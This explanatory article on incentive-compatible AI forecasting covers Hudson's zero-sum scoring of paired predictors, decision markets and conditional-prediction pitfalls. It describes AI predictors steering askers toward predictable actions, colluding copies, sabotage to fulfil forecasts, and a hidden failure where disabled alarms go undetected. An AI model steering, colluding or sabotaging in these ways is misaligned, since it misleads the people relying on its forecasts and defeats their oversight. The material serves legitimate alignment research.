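
A single oracle steers towards predictable actions because its expected score is higher for them. When two equally informed predictors are scored against each other, both get this advantage, so it cancels out. If both are honest, each has an expected score of exactly zero whichever action the asker takes.

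The asker also needs a way to choose an action when the predictors disagree. For each action, it believes the more favorable of the two forecasts, then takes the action whose forecast is best. Hudson called this the optimistic max rule in his 2024 preprint.

In the running example, A has a 50% chance of success and B has a 25% chance. Both predictors know this, and the ordinary score is logarithmic. The table lists each predictor's forecasts for A and B, in that order.

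| Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Action taken | Predictor 1 expects | Predictor 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | B | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 51% | 50%, 25% | B | −0.141 | +0.141 |
| 50%, 51% | 50%, 51% | B | 0 | 0 |

Reporting 20% for A, the lie that worked for a single oracle, now fails because the asker believes the rival's 50% and takes A. The liar loses 0.223 on average. If both predictors tell this lie, the asker takes B, but either predictor could gain 0.223 by telling the truth about A. If both exaggerate B, either could gain 0.141 by reporting 25% for it, since the other's forecast would still lead the asker to take B. The predictor still exaggerating would then do better to stop. Only the honest reports in the first row leave neither predictor with a reason to change.

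A trader in a decision market also gets the difference between two scores, but she can still gain by steering the asker to an action whose previous price was badly wrong. That price may be the asker's own opening price, so no trader loses when it is wrong. Hudson's predictors report at the same time, and one that leaves a forecast wrong gives its rival a chance to profit at its expense. In his project report to Manifund, a funding website, Hudson wrote that he had also found a way to structure decision markets to avoid the problem. He later called those results trivial. He also asked why anyone would run a market instead of just asking paired predictors, once they give honest answers.

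### Why the asker ends up with the best action

Hudson's main theorem concerns *equilibria*, which are sets of reports where no predictor can raise its own expected score by changing only its own report. If there are at least two predictors and all of them know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the asker takes the action it would choose if it knew the probabilities too, and every predictor reports the true probabilities for that action.

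1. A predictor that tells the truth about every action can't expect less than zero, because no forecast has a higher expected score than the true one. Since the payments add up to zero, every predictor must expect exactly zero in equilibrium.
2. Suppose that some forecast makes an action look better than the best action really is. The asker then takes an action because of a false forecast. Another predictor can tell the truth about that action without changing the choice, because the asker still believes the more favorable forecast. The truthful predictor expects a positive score, which contradicts step 1.
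3. Suppose instead that some predictor makes the best action look worse than it is. Another predictor can tell the truth about it. By step 2, no other action looks better, so the asker takes the best action. The truthful predictor again expects a positive score, which contradicts step 1.

Scoring two predictors against each other avoids Othman and Sandholm's result that no symmetric score is quasi-strictly proper under the max rule, because that result applies to a single forecaster. The method works without the asker choosing at random or the score's designer specifying which outcomes are good. The predictors also forecast every possible outcome of the chosen action honestly, whereas rewarding a single oracle for good outcomes can strictly incentivize only an honest report of expected utility.

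The theorem allows false forecasts about the other actions but limits how false they can be. In the example, suppose one predictor reports a 2% chance for B. Its rival could report slightly more than 50% for B, get the asker to choose B, and still score better, because the logarithmic rule penalizes a forecast of 50% less than one of 2% when the true chance is 25%. The same reasoning rules out any forecast for B below about 8%. Forecasts between 8% and 50% are possible in equilibrium, so the asker learns that B is worse than A but not how much worse. The quadratic rule penalizes extreme errors less, so even a forecast of 0% for B is possible in equilibrium.

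### Why the asker believes the better forecast

Without optimism, the zero-sum score isn't enough to ensure that the asker takes the better action. Suppose the asker believes the less favorable forecast for each action. One predictor falsely reports 20% for A, so the asker takes B, the worse action. The honest predictor can't correct the lie, because the asker ignores its forecast of 50% for A. Both predictors expect a score of zero, and the false forecast is never tested, so this is an equilibrium.

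*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes the same trap in a different setting. A *logical inductor* is a program that estimates probabilities, including those of mathematical statements, by running an internal market among simple trading programs. In the paper's example, an agent must take either 5 or 10 dollars and uses a logical inductor to estimate the value of each choice. Taking 10 is worth 1 and taking 5 is worth 0.5. One trader starts with most of the money and buys conditional contracts that hold the estimate for taking 5 at 0.5, which is correct, and the estimate for taking 10 near 0. The agent therefore takes 5. This voids the contracts about taking 10, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. The agent can keep taking 5 forever, because the low estimate for taking 10 is only tested if the agent takes 10.

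The other traders have more accurate estimates but too little money to move the price. An optimistic asker would believe the highest estimate even if little money backed it, take the 10 dollars, and find out that the rich trader was wrong. Hudson thinks zero-sum competition could solve the problem for logical inductors with minor changes to their definition, but he hasn't published a proof.

Garrabrant also considered having the agent take every action occasionally, but found a problem besides the harm from bad actions. An action taken as an experiment may have different effects from the same action taken on purpose. In his second example, the agent gets a small reward for the money it takes and a much larger one if the market predicts it will take 5. The market's prediction is made without knowing when the agent will experiment, so experimenting doesn't change the prediction, and taking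 10 always looks better. The agent settles on taking 10 almost every time and misses the large reward. Likewise, a company that built a wind farm because of a random draw might get different results than if its suppliers had expected the decision. Optimism avoids this problem in equilibrium, because the asker takes the best action on purpose.

### Other ways to combine the forecasts

An asker may find the optimistic rule hard to accept, because it requires a hospital to operate when one adviser says that the operation will probably kill the patient and the other says that it is safe. Hudson acknowledges that an asker may be unwilling to ignore half of the information it has received, and he offers several alternatives.

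The simplest rule is to average the forecasts for each action and take the action with the best average. This works with two predictors if the asker's preferences satisfy *independence*, which means that an asker who prefers one prospect to another still prefers it after both are mixed, in the same proportions, with a third prospect. Anyone who maximizes expected utility satisfies this condition.

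A predictor can then always overcome a rival's attempt to understate the best action's chance of success. Suppose that A has a 70% chance of success and B has 60%, and that the rival reports 5% for A and 60% for B. The other predictor can report 70% for A and the same 5% for B. The averages are then 37.5% for A and 32.5% for B, so the asker takes A, and the rival loses heavily on its 5% forecast. The other predictor's false forecast for B doesn't affect its score because the asker doesn't take B. Since this response is always available, there can't be an equilibrium in which both predictors understate A.

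With three predictors, averaging can fail. If all three report 5% for A and 60% for B, none of them can gain by changing its report, and the asker takes the worse action. Even if one reported 100% for A and 0% for B, the averages would be about 37% and 40%, so the asker would still choose B. In the preprint, Hudson showed that the result holds again if groups of predictors can coordinate, because any two of the three could expose the false forecast together and share the gain. The asker could also pick one predictor at random and follow its forecasts. A truthful predictor then has a one-in-three chance of getting A taken and gaining from it, which is enough to rule out the bad equilibrium. When all the predictors are honest, the asker takes the best action whichever predictor it picks. An asker who averages the forecasts of only two predictors avoids this problem.

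Another rule gets honest forecasts for every available action. The asker takes an action on which the predictors disagree, if there is one, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. A predictor that lies alone about any action creates a disagreement, so the asker tests the lie. If all the predictors tell the same lie, one can create a disagreement by telling the truth, and improve its score. In the only equilibrium, the predictors are all honest about every action, so they agree and the asker takes the best one. But if two honest predictors put the chance that a disastrous plan succeeds at 0.1% and 0.2%, the asker may have to carry out the plan. Hudson points out that even slight errors would make the choice of action unrelated to what the asker wants. His optimistic and averaging rules are much less sensitive to errors, because a small error in a forecast will usually lead the asker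 to an action nearly as good as the best one.

### Why the two scores must cancel

Subtracting too little of the rival's score can leave both predictors with a reason to lie. Suppose each predictor's score is reduced by only a quarter of its rival's. In the running example, both could report just under 25% for A and 25% for B. The asker would take B, and each predictor would expect a score of −0.422. If one of them told the truth about A, the asker would take A and that predictor would expect −0.484. Neither would tell the truth, because three-quarters of the advantage of a predictable action remains.

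Hudson proved a general version of this. If a symmetric score can be quasi-strictly proper with some decision rule, whatever the asker's preferences, it must be a zero-sum score of the kind described here, plus a term that the predictor's own report can't affect. The published theorem uses a stricter definition than the preprint's. It requires the score to strictly reward each predictor for being honest about whichever action the asker takes, even when the reports aren't in equilibrium.

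Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build in a zero-sum score deliberately. But the theorem covers only symmetric scores, so it doesn't rule out rewarding predictors for results.

### Large menus and partly random choices

Describing every action in detail, down to what a diner would order at each restaurant, stops a forecast from influencing its own outcome, but it makes the list of actions very long. Hudson showed that the asker can search this list by repeatedly splitting it in two, asking what would happen if it chose from each half, and discarding the worse half. With 1,000 actions, this takes ten comparisons. The diner might first choose a cuisine, then a restaurant, and finally a dish.

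Because the early forecasts depend on what the asker will do later, Hudson's proof has to rule out a return of the problem of forecasts that influence their own outcomes. It works backwards from the last comparison. When two actions remain, the main theorem ensures that the asker takes the better one. The predictors can foresee this one step earlier, so a forecast for "choosing from this half" is in effect a forecast for the best action in it. No predictor gains by steering the search to a different path, because each path has an expected score of zero.

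A shortcut needs only one comparison. The asker first has a predictor forecast which action the asker will take, and rewards that forecast for accuracy as usual. The asker then uses zero-sum scoring to compare the named action with all the other actions as a group. If the named action is the best one, the asker takes it. Naming any other action would be a mistake, because that action would lose the comparison.

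Some askers want accurate forecasts even for actions they don't take. Hudson's example is a developer training an AI system that proposes actions. Only one proposal can be carried out, so the developer grades the others by their predicted outcomes. If the predictor steers the choice, the system learns to propose predictable actions instead of good ones.

A single oracle gives honest forecasts for every action only if the asker's decision rule has full support, and the asker may be unwilling to take a disastrous action even rarely. With zero-sum scoring, the asker can draw at random among only the acceptable actions and still get honest forecasts for all of them. The asker must again believe the more favorable forecast for each action, and the draw must meet three conditions:

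- Improving the forecast for an action never removes that action from the draw.
- Worsening the forecast for one action never removes another.
- Changing the forecast for an excluded action has no effect on the draw as long as the action stays excluded.

For example, an asker might take the best-looking action 90% of the time and otherwise draw from the remaining actions whose forecasts are at least 20%. Suppose the actions are A, B and C, and C is certain to fail. If both predictors report 1% for A, the asker excludes it and takes B. Either predictor could then report A's true chance of success, 50%. The asker would put A back in the draw, and that predictor would gain an average of 1.61 each time the asker took A. If a predictor instead reports 30% for C, the asker will sometimes take C, and that predictor will lose. In equilibrium, the asker never takes C, and it takes A and B with the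 same probabilities as if it had known the truth.

The asker doesn't need to divide the scores by the actions' probabilities, since honest predictors expect a score of zero on every action and have no reason to change the odds of any of them. This avoids the very large scores that random choice requires with a single oracle, though a system that learns from its scores will still learn slowly about actions the asker rarely takes.

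### Training a small network against itself

Hudson tested the theory on a small artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. A neural network with random settings determined the true probability of each outcome from the action and eight context variables. A simulated asker with random preferences chose an action by *softmax*, which gives every action some chance but favors those with higher forecast utility. The asker combined conflicting forecasts optimistically.

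Hudson trained another network to forecast the outcomes using the logarithmic score. *Gradient descent*, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a network in whatever direction most improves its score. In most training, that calculation ignores any effect of the forecasts on events. Hudson included the effect of the forecasts on the asker's choice, so training directly rewarded the network for steering. He compared three methods:

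- In ordinary training, the network received its own score.
- In "exact" zero-sum training, the network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts.
- In the third method, he produced two slightly different forecasts from the same network by randomly switching off some of its units, a technique called dropout, and scored them against each other.

The ordinary network became the most accurate about the actions the asker took, because it steered the asker toward predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the asker's utility stopped improving during the fall. Under both zero-sum methods, accuracy and utility kept rising. Hudson explains that steering reinforced itself because the worse the network's forecast for an action was, the more it gained by keeping the asker from that action and the less it gained by improving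 the forecast.

A second experiment started with a network that had already learned to steer. Hudson retrained it with each of the two zero-sum methods and with ordinary scoring that ignored the effect on the asker's choice. The dropout method removed steering faster and more completely than ordinary scoring did. Its advantage over the exact method wasn't statistically significant.

The exact method performed about as well as ignoring the forecast's influence on the choice, and a short calculation shows why. The network's expected payoff on action $a$ is the probability of that action multiplied by the difference between the two scores. A small change in the forecast changes both the probability and the network's own score. The effect of the change in probability is multiplied by the difference in scores, which is zero for identical copies, so only the effect on the network's own score remains.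 In this setting, a developer could therefore get the benefit of exact zero-sum scoring from a single predictor by leaving the influence out of the calculation. The competition would matter more for a system that worked out its own influence and chose its answers accordingly.

Hudson isn't sure why dropout did better. In the preprint, he suggested that the asker took a wider range of actions during training. In the published version, he suggested that small differences between the forecasts gave the more accurate predictor an incentive to get the disputed action taken, which exposed errors that would otherwise have persisted. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

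Hudson also repeated the tests with averaged forecasts, with the quadratic score, with more than two predictors, with a network first trained on historical data, and with an asker who took only actions of above-median expected utility. None of these changes made a major difference. The last one matters most for the theory, because softmax gives every action some chance of being chosen, whereas the main theorem is about an asker who always takes the action that looks best. None of the experiments tested that rule. Hudson named a more complex environment with real-world data as a next step, but the later work he lists is on corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that don't resist correction.

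### Predictors that know different things

The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, and it can fail if one knows more than another. Suppose Predictor 1 knows that A has a 50% chance of success and B has a 25% chance. Predictor 2 is right about A but believes that B's chance is only 5%. If Predictor 1 is honest, the asker takes A and Predictor 1 expects a score of zero. If it instead reports slightly more than 50% for B, the optimistic asker takes B. Predictor 1 then expects to gain about 0.094, because Predictor 2's forecast for B is even worse than its own. The asker's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%. Predictor 2 has no reason to prevent this, because it believes that B will almost certainly fail and that it will therefore win.

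A better-informed predictor has an incentive to steer the asker toward whichever action its rival is least informed about. Othman and Sandholm's decision market had the same weakness. An uninformed rival that always reports 50% gives even less protection, because its logarithmic score is the same whatever happens, and subtracting a constant from the other predictor's score doesn't change that predictor's incentives.

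When the two predictors have different evidence, it is also hard to say what an honest forecast is. If an optimistic asker takes an action that one predictor rated poorly, the other must have rated it highly, perhaps for a good reason. A predictor that anticipates this will forecast what would happen given that the asker takes the action despite that predictor's doubts, and this forecast may differ from what the predictor believes when it reports.

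Hudson spent much of the project on this problem. In his report to Manifund, he said that a solution was the only result he had hoped for and failed to get, and that one probably doesn't exist without unrealistic assumptions. He considers the problem less urgent if both predictors are versions of one model with access to the same information, and he notes that differences in information had no effect in his experiments. But the danger comes from a predictor that can predict where its rival is weak, and a network can't do that when the disagreements are random, as they are with dropout.

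If developers train two separate models, competition may narrow the gap between them. Hudson agreed that training tends to narrow it, but said nobody knows how small the gap must be and that the models might start far apart.

Johannes Treutlein, who worked with Hudson on the first version of the proposal, saw no reason in principle why one model couldn't act as both predictors, since both have the same objective. But he pointed out that under the max rule, a tiny change in a forecast almost never changes the action taken. Gradient descent therefore improves only the forecast for the action the asker already takes, and doesn't correct a false forecast about a better action. To reach the honest equilibrium, training would have to try all the actions or use a method that makes larger changes, such as random search. With random search, the zero-sum score would still favor honesty, whereas the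 ordinary score would favor steering.

### Collusion and commitment

The predictors can't both raise their scores by colluding, because the total is always zero. But if they share some other goal, they give up very little by colluding. If both want the asker to take B and both report 20% for A, each still expects a score of zero, as it would if both were honest. The only obstacle is that either could gain 0.223 by breaking the agreement, and a predictor that cared enough about the shared goal would forgo that gain.

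Zero-sum scoring might not encourage honesty when the two predictors are copies of one model. The theorem assumes that each predictor treats its rival's report as fixed, but a model might instead reason that its copy will give the same answer it does. Every report, true or false, would then have an expected score of zero, so the score would no longer favor honesty. As Treutlein proposed, developers can hold the rival's score fixed when they calculate how to adjust the model during training, but this doesn't determine how the trained model will reason about its copy.

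The zero-sum score also removes the incentive to make the world more or less predictable, since either change affects both predictors equally. It doesn't remove a predictor's incentive to make its own forecast come true. A predictor that could sabotage the solar plant could forecast failure, cause it, and outscore a rival that forecast success. Hudson accepts this, but replies that by default a predictive model can only make predictions.

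The theorem describes what predictors report at equilibrium, but even well-matched predictors may reach it slowly or never. Honesty has an advantage even outside equilibrium, because a predictor that has correct beliefs and reports all of them can't expect to lose, whatever its rival does.

The asker has to keep its promise to be optimistic. If a hospital would refuse to operate whenever either predictor forecast a death, a predictor could rule out the operation with a false forecast that nobody would test. Random choice requires a similar promise, but an asker who chooses at random will sometimes have to take an action that everyone agrees is worse, while an optimistic asker's promise matters only when the predictors disagree. They agree about the best action in equilibrium, but they will often disagree during training, so the asker will have to take actions that one of them predicted would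 be disastrous.

### One predictor to recommend and another to forecast

Caspar Oesterheld, one of the developers of decision scoring rules, replied to Hudson's first version that an asker with two predictors could use a simpler method. The asker takes the action the first predictor recommends and rewards that predictor in proportion to the resulting utility. The second predictor forecasts that action's outcome and gets an ordinary strictly proper score. In the running example, the first predictor does best by recommending A and the second by forecasting 50%. The second predictor can't influence the choice, since the asker has already settled on the recommended action.

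This arrangement works even when the two predictors have different beliefs, the case where Hudson's proposal is weakest. Oesterheld asked what concrete advantage zero-sum scoring had over this arrangement.

Hudson answered that his method doesn't require anyone to specify the asker's utility function. Oesterheld replied that his own method doesn't either, since the asker only has to grade the one outcome that occurs. He thought people would judge single outcomes much better than the huge probability distributions they would have to compare under Hudson's scheme. He also worried that predictors would learn to find actions whose distributions look good to a person.

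Hudson thought it much safer for a person to choose while looking at the predicted consequences than for a specified utility function to effectively make the choice. An AI system that searches for actions with high utility will tend to find ones where the specification overlooked something bad, whereas a person comparing forecasts doesn't select for such oversights. Oesterheld granted this for the sake of argument but denied that it favored zero-sum scoring. A person could still make the choice by requesting the full table from a single oracle and reading it, and then score the oracle with a decision scoring rule.

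They did not settle the matter, and each seems partly right. Oesterheld's schemes need less advance specification than Hudson suggested, but they still reward a predictor when the asker grades the outcome highly, even if that outcome has misled the asker or changed what the asker wants. Zero-sum scoring gives no such reward, but it relies on the asker being able to read the forecasts. Hudson later conceded that people already struggle to evaluate distributions over ten or more outcomes. He suggested having two other AI systems debate how to group the outcomes into a few clusters, until splitting the clusters further wouldn't change the asker's mind. The forecast would be fixed by then, so the debaters could mislead the asker only by choosing which parts of it to show.

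After talking with Treutlein, Oesterheld identified one clear advantage of zero-sum scoring, though he didn't consider it very important. It works for askers who don't maximize expected utility, such as the hospital that would rather toss a coin between two kidney patients than pick one. The hospital can list the toss as a third action. The two predictors then forecast the result of each action, and neither gains by steering the hospital away from the toss.

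## What honest conditional answers leave open

Even if one of these schemes works and the oracle honestly reports what it believes about every action on the menu, the asker can still choose a bad action, because an honest forecast may not include the information the asker needs.

### Actions described too loosely

Hudson gives the example of someone choosing between pizza and a hamburger for lunch, who asks how much he would enjoy each without specifying a restaurant. Suppose a hamburger has a 50% chance of being a good lunch at an independent restaurant and a 10% chance at a cheap chain, and a pizza has a 20% chance anywhere. If the diner expects a bad hamburger, he will go to the chain to save money. Otherwise he will go to the independent restaurant.

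| Forecast for hamburger | Forecast for pizza | What he eats | Chance of a good lunch | Oracle's expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | Hamburger, independent restaurant | 50% | −0.693 |
| 10% | 20% | Pizza | 20% | −0.500 |

Both reports are honest. If the diner had ordered a hamburger after reading the 10% forecast, he would have gone to the chain, where 10% is correct. A single oracle with an ordinary score therefore has an incentive to give the report that leads him to the worse lunch, and can do so without saying anything false.

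Competition between two predictors would help in this example. If both predictors report 10% for the hamburger, either can report 50% instead. A diner who believes the more favorable forecast then goes to the independent restaurant, and the predictor that changed its report gains about 0.51 on average.

The simpler remedy is to list each restaurant separately, so that every option has only one honest forecast. Hudson's halving search keeps the longer list manageable. He thinks that a complete description of the action removes the forecast's influence, and that a detailed but incomplete one may make the influence too small to matter.

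A prediction can also affect the outcome without changing which action is chosen. A diner who reads that he will love his lunch may enjoy it more because he read that, or may expect too much and be disappointed. Making the prediction conditional on a specific restaurant and dish doesn't prevent either effect.

### When conditioning is enough

Boeken and colleagues used diagrams with arrows from causes to effects to work out when a conditional question is sure to have a correct answer. An outcome is *forecast-invariant* given the action if its probabilities given that action are the same whatever the forecast was. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.

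Without forecast-invariance, the diagram alone provably can't guarantee that a correct forecast exists. If another path leads from the forecast to the outcome, some cases that fit the diagram have no correct forecast, such as a contrarian diner who enjoys a restaurant exactly when the forecast gave him less than an even chance of enjoying it. Other cases with the same diagram may have a correct forecast, as the bank-run example does.

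Forecast-invariance ensures that an honest answer exists, but ordinary proper scoring may still give a different answer a better score, because the oracle can gain by steering the choice toward a more predictable action. Boeken and colleagues proved that two other scoring methods avoid this problem.

One scheme rewards the oracle with the asker's utility plus an accuracy bonus too small to make a worse action attractive. Suppose the project Steady is certain to make $5 million, while Gamble now has a 52% chance of making $10 million and otherwise makes nothing. The asker gets one point of utility per million dollars, so Gamble's expected utility is 0.2 points higher. The bonus is a quadratic score for the full forecast, rescaled to run from zero to a chosen maximum.

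| Largest possible bonus | Honest oracle's total if the asker takes Steady | Honest oracle's total if the asker takes Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6.00 | 5.95 |
| 0.1 points | 5.10 | 5.28 |

With the larger bonus, the oracle gains by steering the asker to Steady, but with the smaller one, it does best by getting the asker to choose Gamble and forecasting Gamble's results honestly.

This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem that an asker can strictly reward honesty about expected utility but nothing else. Their argument uses pairs of actions that are almost equally good, whereas Boeken and colleagues assume that the asker knows a minimum gap between any two actions. They suggest such a gap is plausible for a yes-or-no choice with high stakes, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign.

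The other solution removes the advantage of predictable actions from the score. If an action's true chance of success is $p$ and the oracle forecasts $f$, the expected squared error is

$$(p-f)^2+p(1-p).$$

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second how unpredictable the action is. An oracle steers to make the second term smaller, so the asker should penalize only the first. The asker doesn't know $p$, but it can estimate the first term if it takes the same action several times after the same forecast. If the action succeeds in a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ attempts, the penalty is

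$$(\hat p-f)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

Two attempts at an action are enough to compute a penalty whose average is the square of the oracle's forecast error. Suppose that action B has a 25% chance of success and the oracle forecasts 25%. The penalty is 0.5625 if both attempts succeed, −0.1875 if one does, and 0.0625 if neither does. Weighted by their probabilities, these average zero. If the oracle forecasts 35% instead, the average penalty is 0.01, the square of its ten-point error.

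This method works even without forecast-invariance, as long as a correct forecast exists. If the newspaper in the bank-run example could repeat its forecast for many similar banks, it could use this penalty to remove the oracle's reason to exaggerate the danger. But the forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all have an expected penalty of zero, so the oracle would have no reason to choose the one that keeps most banks safe.

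Because of the same indifference, the method stops the oracle from gaining by steering but doesn't make it lose. In the running example, A has a 50% chance of success. An honest oracle expects a penalty of zero, and so does one that reports 20% for A and gets B chosen. If the asker gave every action some chance of being chosen, the oracle would expect to lose by lying, and the asker wouldn't need to know the exact probabilities, which the inverse-probability score requires. The method is also useless for a decision that the asker makes only once.

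### What the choice itself reveals

A hidden factor often influences both the action and the outcome, because people have reasons for what they do. Suppose a company's board is deciding whether to cut costs and asks an oracle for the company's chance of survival. The board knows whether the finances are weak or sound. The oracle doesn't, and considers the two equally likely. Cutting costs raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points in either case. But the oracle expects the board to make cuts 90% of the time if the finances are weak, and 10% of the time if they are sound.

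| | Chance of survival with cuts | Chance of survival without cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak finances | 40% | 30% |
| Sound finances | 90% | 80% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 55% |
| Honest conditional forecast | 45% | 75% |

The forecasts in the last row are correct. If the board cuts costs, its finances are probably weak, and 45% of the companies in that position survive. Strictly proper scoring rewards the oracle for giving that forecast. Yet a board that treats the two figures as the effects of its choice will conclude that cutting costs lowers the chance of survival by 30 points, when cutting costs raises that chance by 10 points.

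Statisticians write $P(Y\mid A)$ for the probability of an outcome given that somebody takes an action, and $P(Y\mid \mathrm{do}(A))$ for its probability if somebody makes the action happen regardless of the usual reasons for it. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person should choose an action for what it is evidence of or for what it causes, but the disagreement doesn't matter here because the board already knows the state of its finances, and given this, both approaches favor cuts.

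The board can solve the problem by sharing what it knows with the oracle. If the finances are weak, the oracle will forecast 40% with cuts and 30% without. Boeken and colleagues likewise show that their results still hold when there is a common cause, as long as the forecast accounts for it.

### The argument about decision markets

Hanson calls government by decision markets *futarchy*. The 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* used an election to show how a society governed this way could make a wrong decision, because prices reflect what a decision is evidence of as well as what it causes. The argument became widely known through *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight. One of its examples is a market on Tesla's share price if the board fires Elon Musk. A low price might mean that traders expect the firing to do harm, or that they expect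 the board to fire him only if the company is already in trouble.

Dynomight argues that prices can favour the worse option even if the market makes the decision, so that nobody's private reasons affect it. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy and sell a contract on each coin for a week, and then the organiser tosses the coin whose contract has the higher price. That contract pays a dollar for heads, and buyers of the other get their money back. Traders should pay more for B, although A is slightly more likely to land heads. B's buyers will collect a dollar if it always lands heads, and if somebody discovers during the week that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get a refund.

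Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market in which everyone learned B's nature a day before it closed. According to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders priced B far above A before then, but the closing prices were right. The early prices were misleading estimates, but they did no harm because nobody acted on them.

Dynomight then described a version that can go wrong at the close. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that trading ends at once and a 1 in 30 chance that B's nature becomes public. Each event is equally likely to come first. If trading ends first, a contract on B is worth 59 cents on average. If the news comes first, the contract either pays a dollar or returns its price, $u$. So

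$$u=\tfrac12(0.59)+\tfrac12(0.59+0.41u),$$

which gives a price of about 74 cents. If trading ends before the news, the organiser tosses B, the worse coin. The loss here is only one percentage point, but it can be much larger. If B had only a 45% chance of always landing heads, the same calculation would price it at 62 cents, still above A.

Hanson accepts both calculations. He replies that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set the prices and before somebody makes the decision. An asker can avoid it by announcing when it will decide and acting on the prices at that moment. If it doesn't know when it will want to act, it can add "wait" to its options each day. A contract on tossing B today is then worth 59 cents, because the asker can't use tomorrow's news to decide whether to toss it today.

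An oracle's forecasts can mislead in the same way without a market. Suppose a surgeon asks for a patient's chance of surviving an operation, and she will see a scan before deciding whether to operate. An honest oracle may answer 90%, because she will operate only if the scan is clear. If she operates today without waiting for the scan, the chance may be only 60%.

A commenter on Dynomight's essay made a related point about traders whose own trades change the decision. Suppose a trader believes that a coin has a 40% chance of heads, and accidentally pushes its price above the level at which the organiser will toss it. She can't take the high price as evidence that somebody knows the coin is good, because she caused it herself. Similarly, a single oracle under the max rule learns nothing new from the choice, because its own report determines the action. If the board in the earlier example promised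 to follow the forecasts whatever it knew about its finances, the honest forecasts would become 65% and 55%.

The oracle must expect the board to keep its promise. An oracle that had learned from past boards would still report 45% and 75%. The board would then make no cuts, and the result would show that 75% was too high, but the 45% figure would go untested.

With many traders, each one can still learn something from the others' collective choice. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a rejoinder to Hanson, describes a proposal to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square, which would slightly reduce national welfare. If traders believe that the market approves such projects only when the economy is strong, they will pay more for contracts that depend on approval, and the proposal may pass. This can happen only if the closing prices leave out some of what traders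 know about the economy, since approval would otherwise reveal nothing new. The essay accepts that the bias shrinks when traders are well informed, but adds that an organisation whose traders already agree has little need for a market.

The evidence from real markets is thin. The rejoinder cites conditional markets at Ford, where employees traded on whether customers would like a feature if the company tested it. Prices for the less popular features were much too high, perhaps because traders thought Ford would test only promising ones. But Ford may have cancelled some of those markets instead of settling them, so the prices could have been too high for other reasons.

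Hanson thinks the bias rarely changes a decision. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he constructed a case in which it makes a company keep a chief executive it should dismiss, then varied the relationship between the values of the two options and found few other cases in which the bias changed the decision. This result applies to his diagrams and doesn't establish how often real askers act on knowledge that their forecasters lack. For an AI oracle, that depends largely on how much the asker tells it.

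### What random choice repairs

If the board tossed a coin to decide on the cuts, its choice would reveal nothing about its finances, and the honest forecasts would be 65% and 55%. If it instead tossed a coin 5% of the time and otherwise decided as before, the honest forecasts would move only from 45% and 75% to about 46% and 74%. The rejoinder to Hanson shows that randomizing a small share of decisions weakens the link between hidden conditions and the choice by only that share.

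The asker can do better by changing the question. In 2006, Hanson suggested rolling two dice, deciding by coin toss if both show a one, and looking only at forecasts for that case. The board would ask for the chance of survival given that it cuts costs *because of the coin*. Those forecasts would be 65% and 55%, however rarely the board used the coin.

According to the rejoinder, settling the market only when the choice is random makes manipulation cheap. Suppose that the market settles only 1% of the time, when a coin decides which of two firms gets a government contract, and that officials otherwise follow the higher price 80% of the time. A bad contractor could then risk about 158 times the contract's value to keep its price higher and still break even. This calculation assumes that traders' gains and losses aren't increased to offset how rarely the market settles. Multiplying them all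 by 100 would restore the expected cost of manipulation, but would bring back the very large payments that random choice requires.

The inverse-probability score can also correct for the board's hidden knowledge, provided the board divides by the probability it actually used, given everything it knew. If it cuts costs with 90% probability when finances are weak and 10% when they are sound, it divides the score for a decision to cut by 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly. Both conditions then count equally, and the oracle does best by forecasting 65%. The correction fails if the board's knowledge ever makes it certain to choose one way.

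In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposed that decision markets that accept or reject proposed changes should reject at random about 5% of the changes they would otherwise have accepted. This is a less harmful kind of randomness, because failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, though the estimates for adopted changes could still be biased. A reader questioned whether even the estimates for no change would be good, since the forecasts would have to be about the random rejections specifically.

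None of this helps with the loosely described lunch. If a coin flip selects "hamburger", the diner still chooses the restaurant after reading the forecast, and the forecast can still affect his enjoyment directly.

### Judging the forecasts

An asker with honest forecasts of every action's effects still has to decide which forecast is best. For a serious decision, the forecast for each action might cover thousands of possible outcomes. Hudson preferred having a person choose to maximizing a written utility function, because a person choosing between forecasts "isn't pushing in any particular direction" that would make bad outcomes easy to overlook. Oesterheld objected that predictors would then have an incentive to find actions whose outcome distributions look good to a person, and could exploit people's systematic mistakes about risk.

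Hudson's point seems right for a short list of actions, but choosing the best-looking action from a long list favors actions the asker overrates. Suppose that 100 actions are equally good, and that the asker's judgement of each is off by a random amount, typically about 10 points. The action that looks best will on average look about 25 points better than it is. This can happen even if every forecast is honest, and the longer the list, the more the asker will overrate its choice.

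Honest forecasts can also be badly informed. In Oesterheld's example, someone chooses between chocolate ice cream, strawberry ice cream and mud. A predictor that is sure the person won't eat mud has little reason to work out what eating it would be like. In real decisions, the predictor neglects actions it expects the asker to dislike, so it may forecast an unfamiliar but excellent option carelessly.

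Even an asker that reads every forecast perfectly can score predictions only against what it eventually observes. Suppose two contractors offer to maintain a company's wind turbines, and the company asks an oracle what the safety sensors will show under each. One contractor would keep the turbines in good repair, while the other would disable the alarms. The oracle could honestly predict that the sensors will report no faults for a year in either case, so its two forecasts would be identical.

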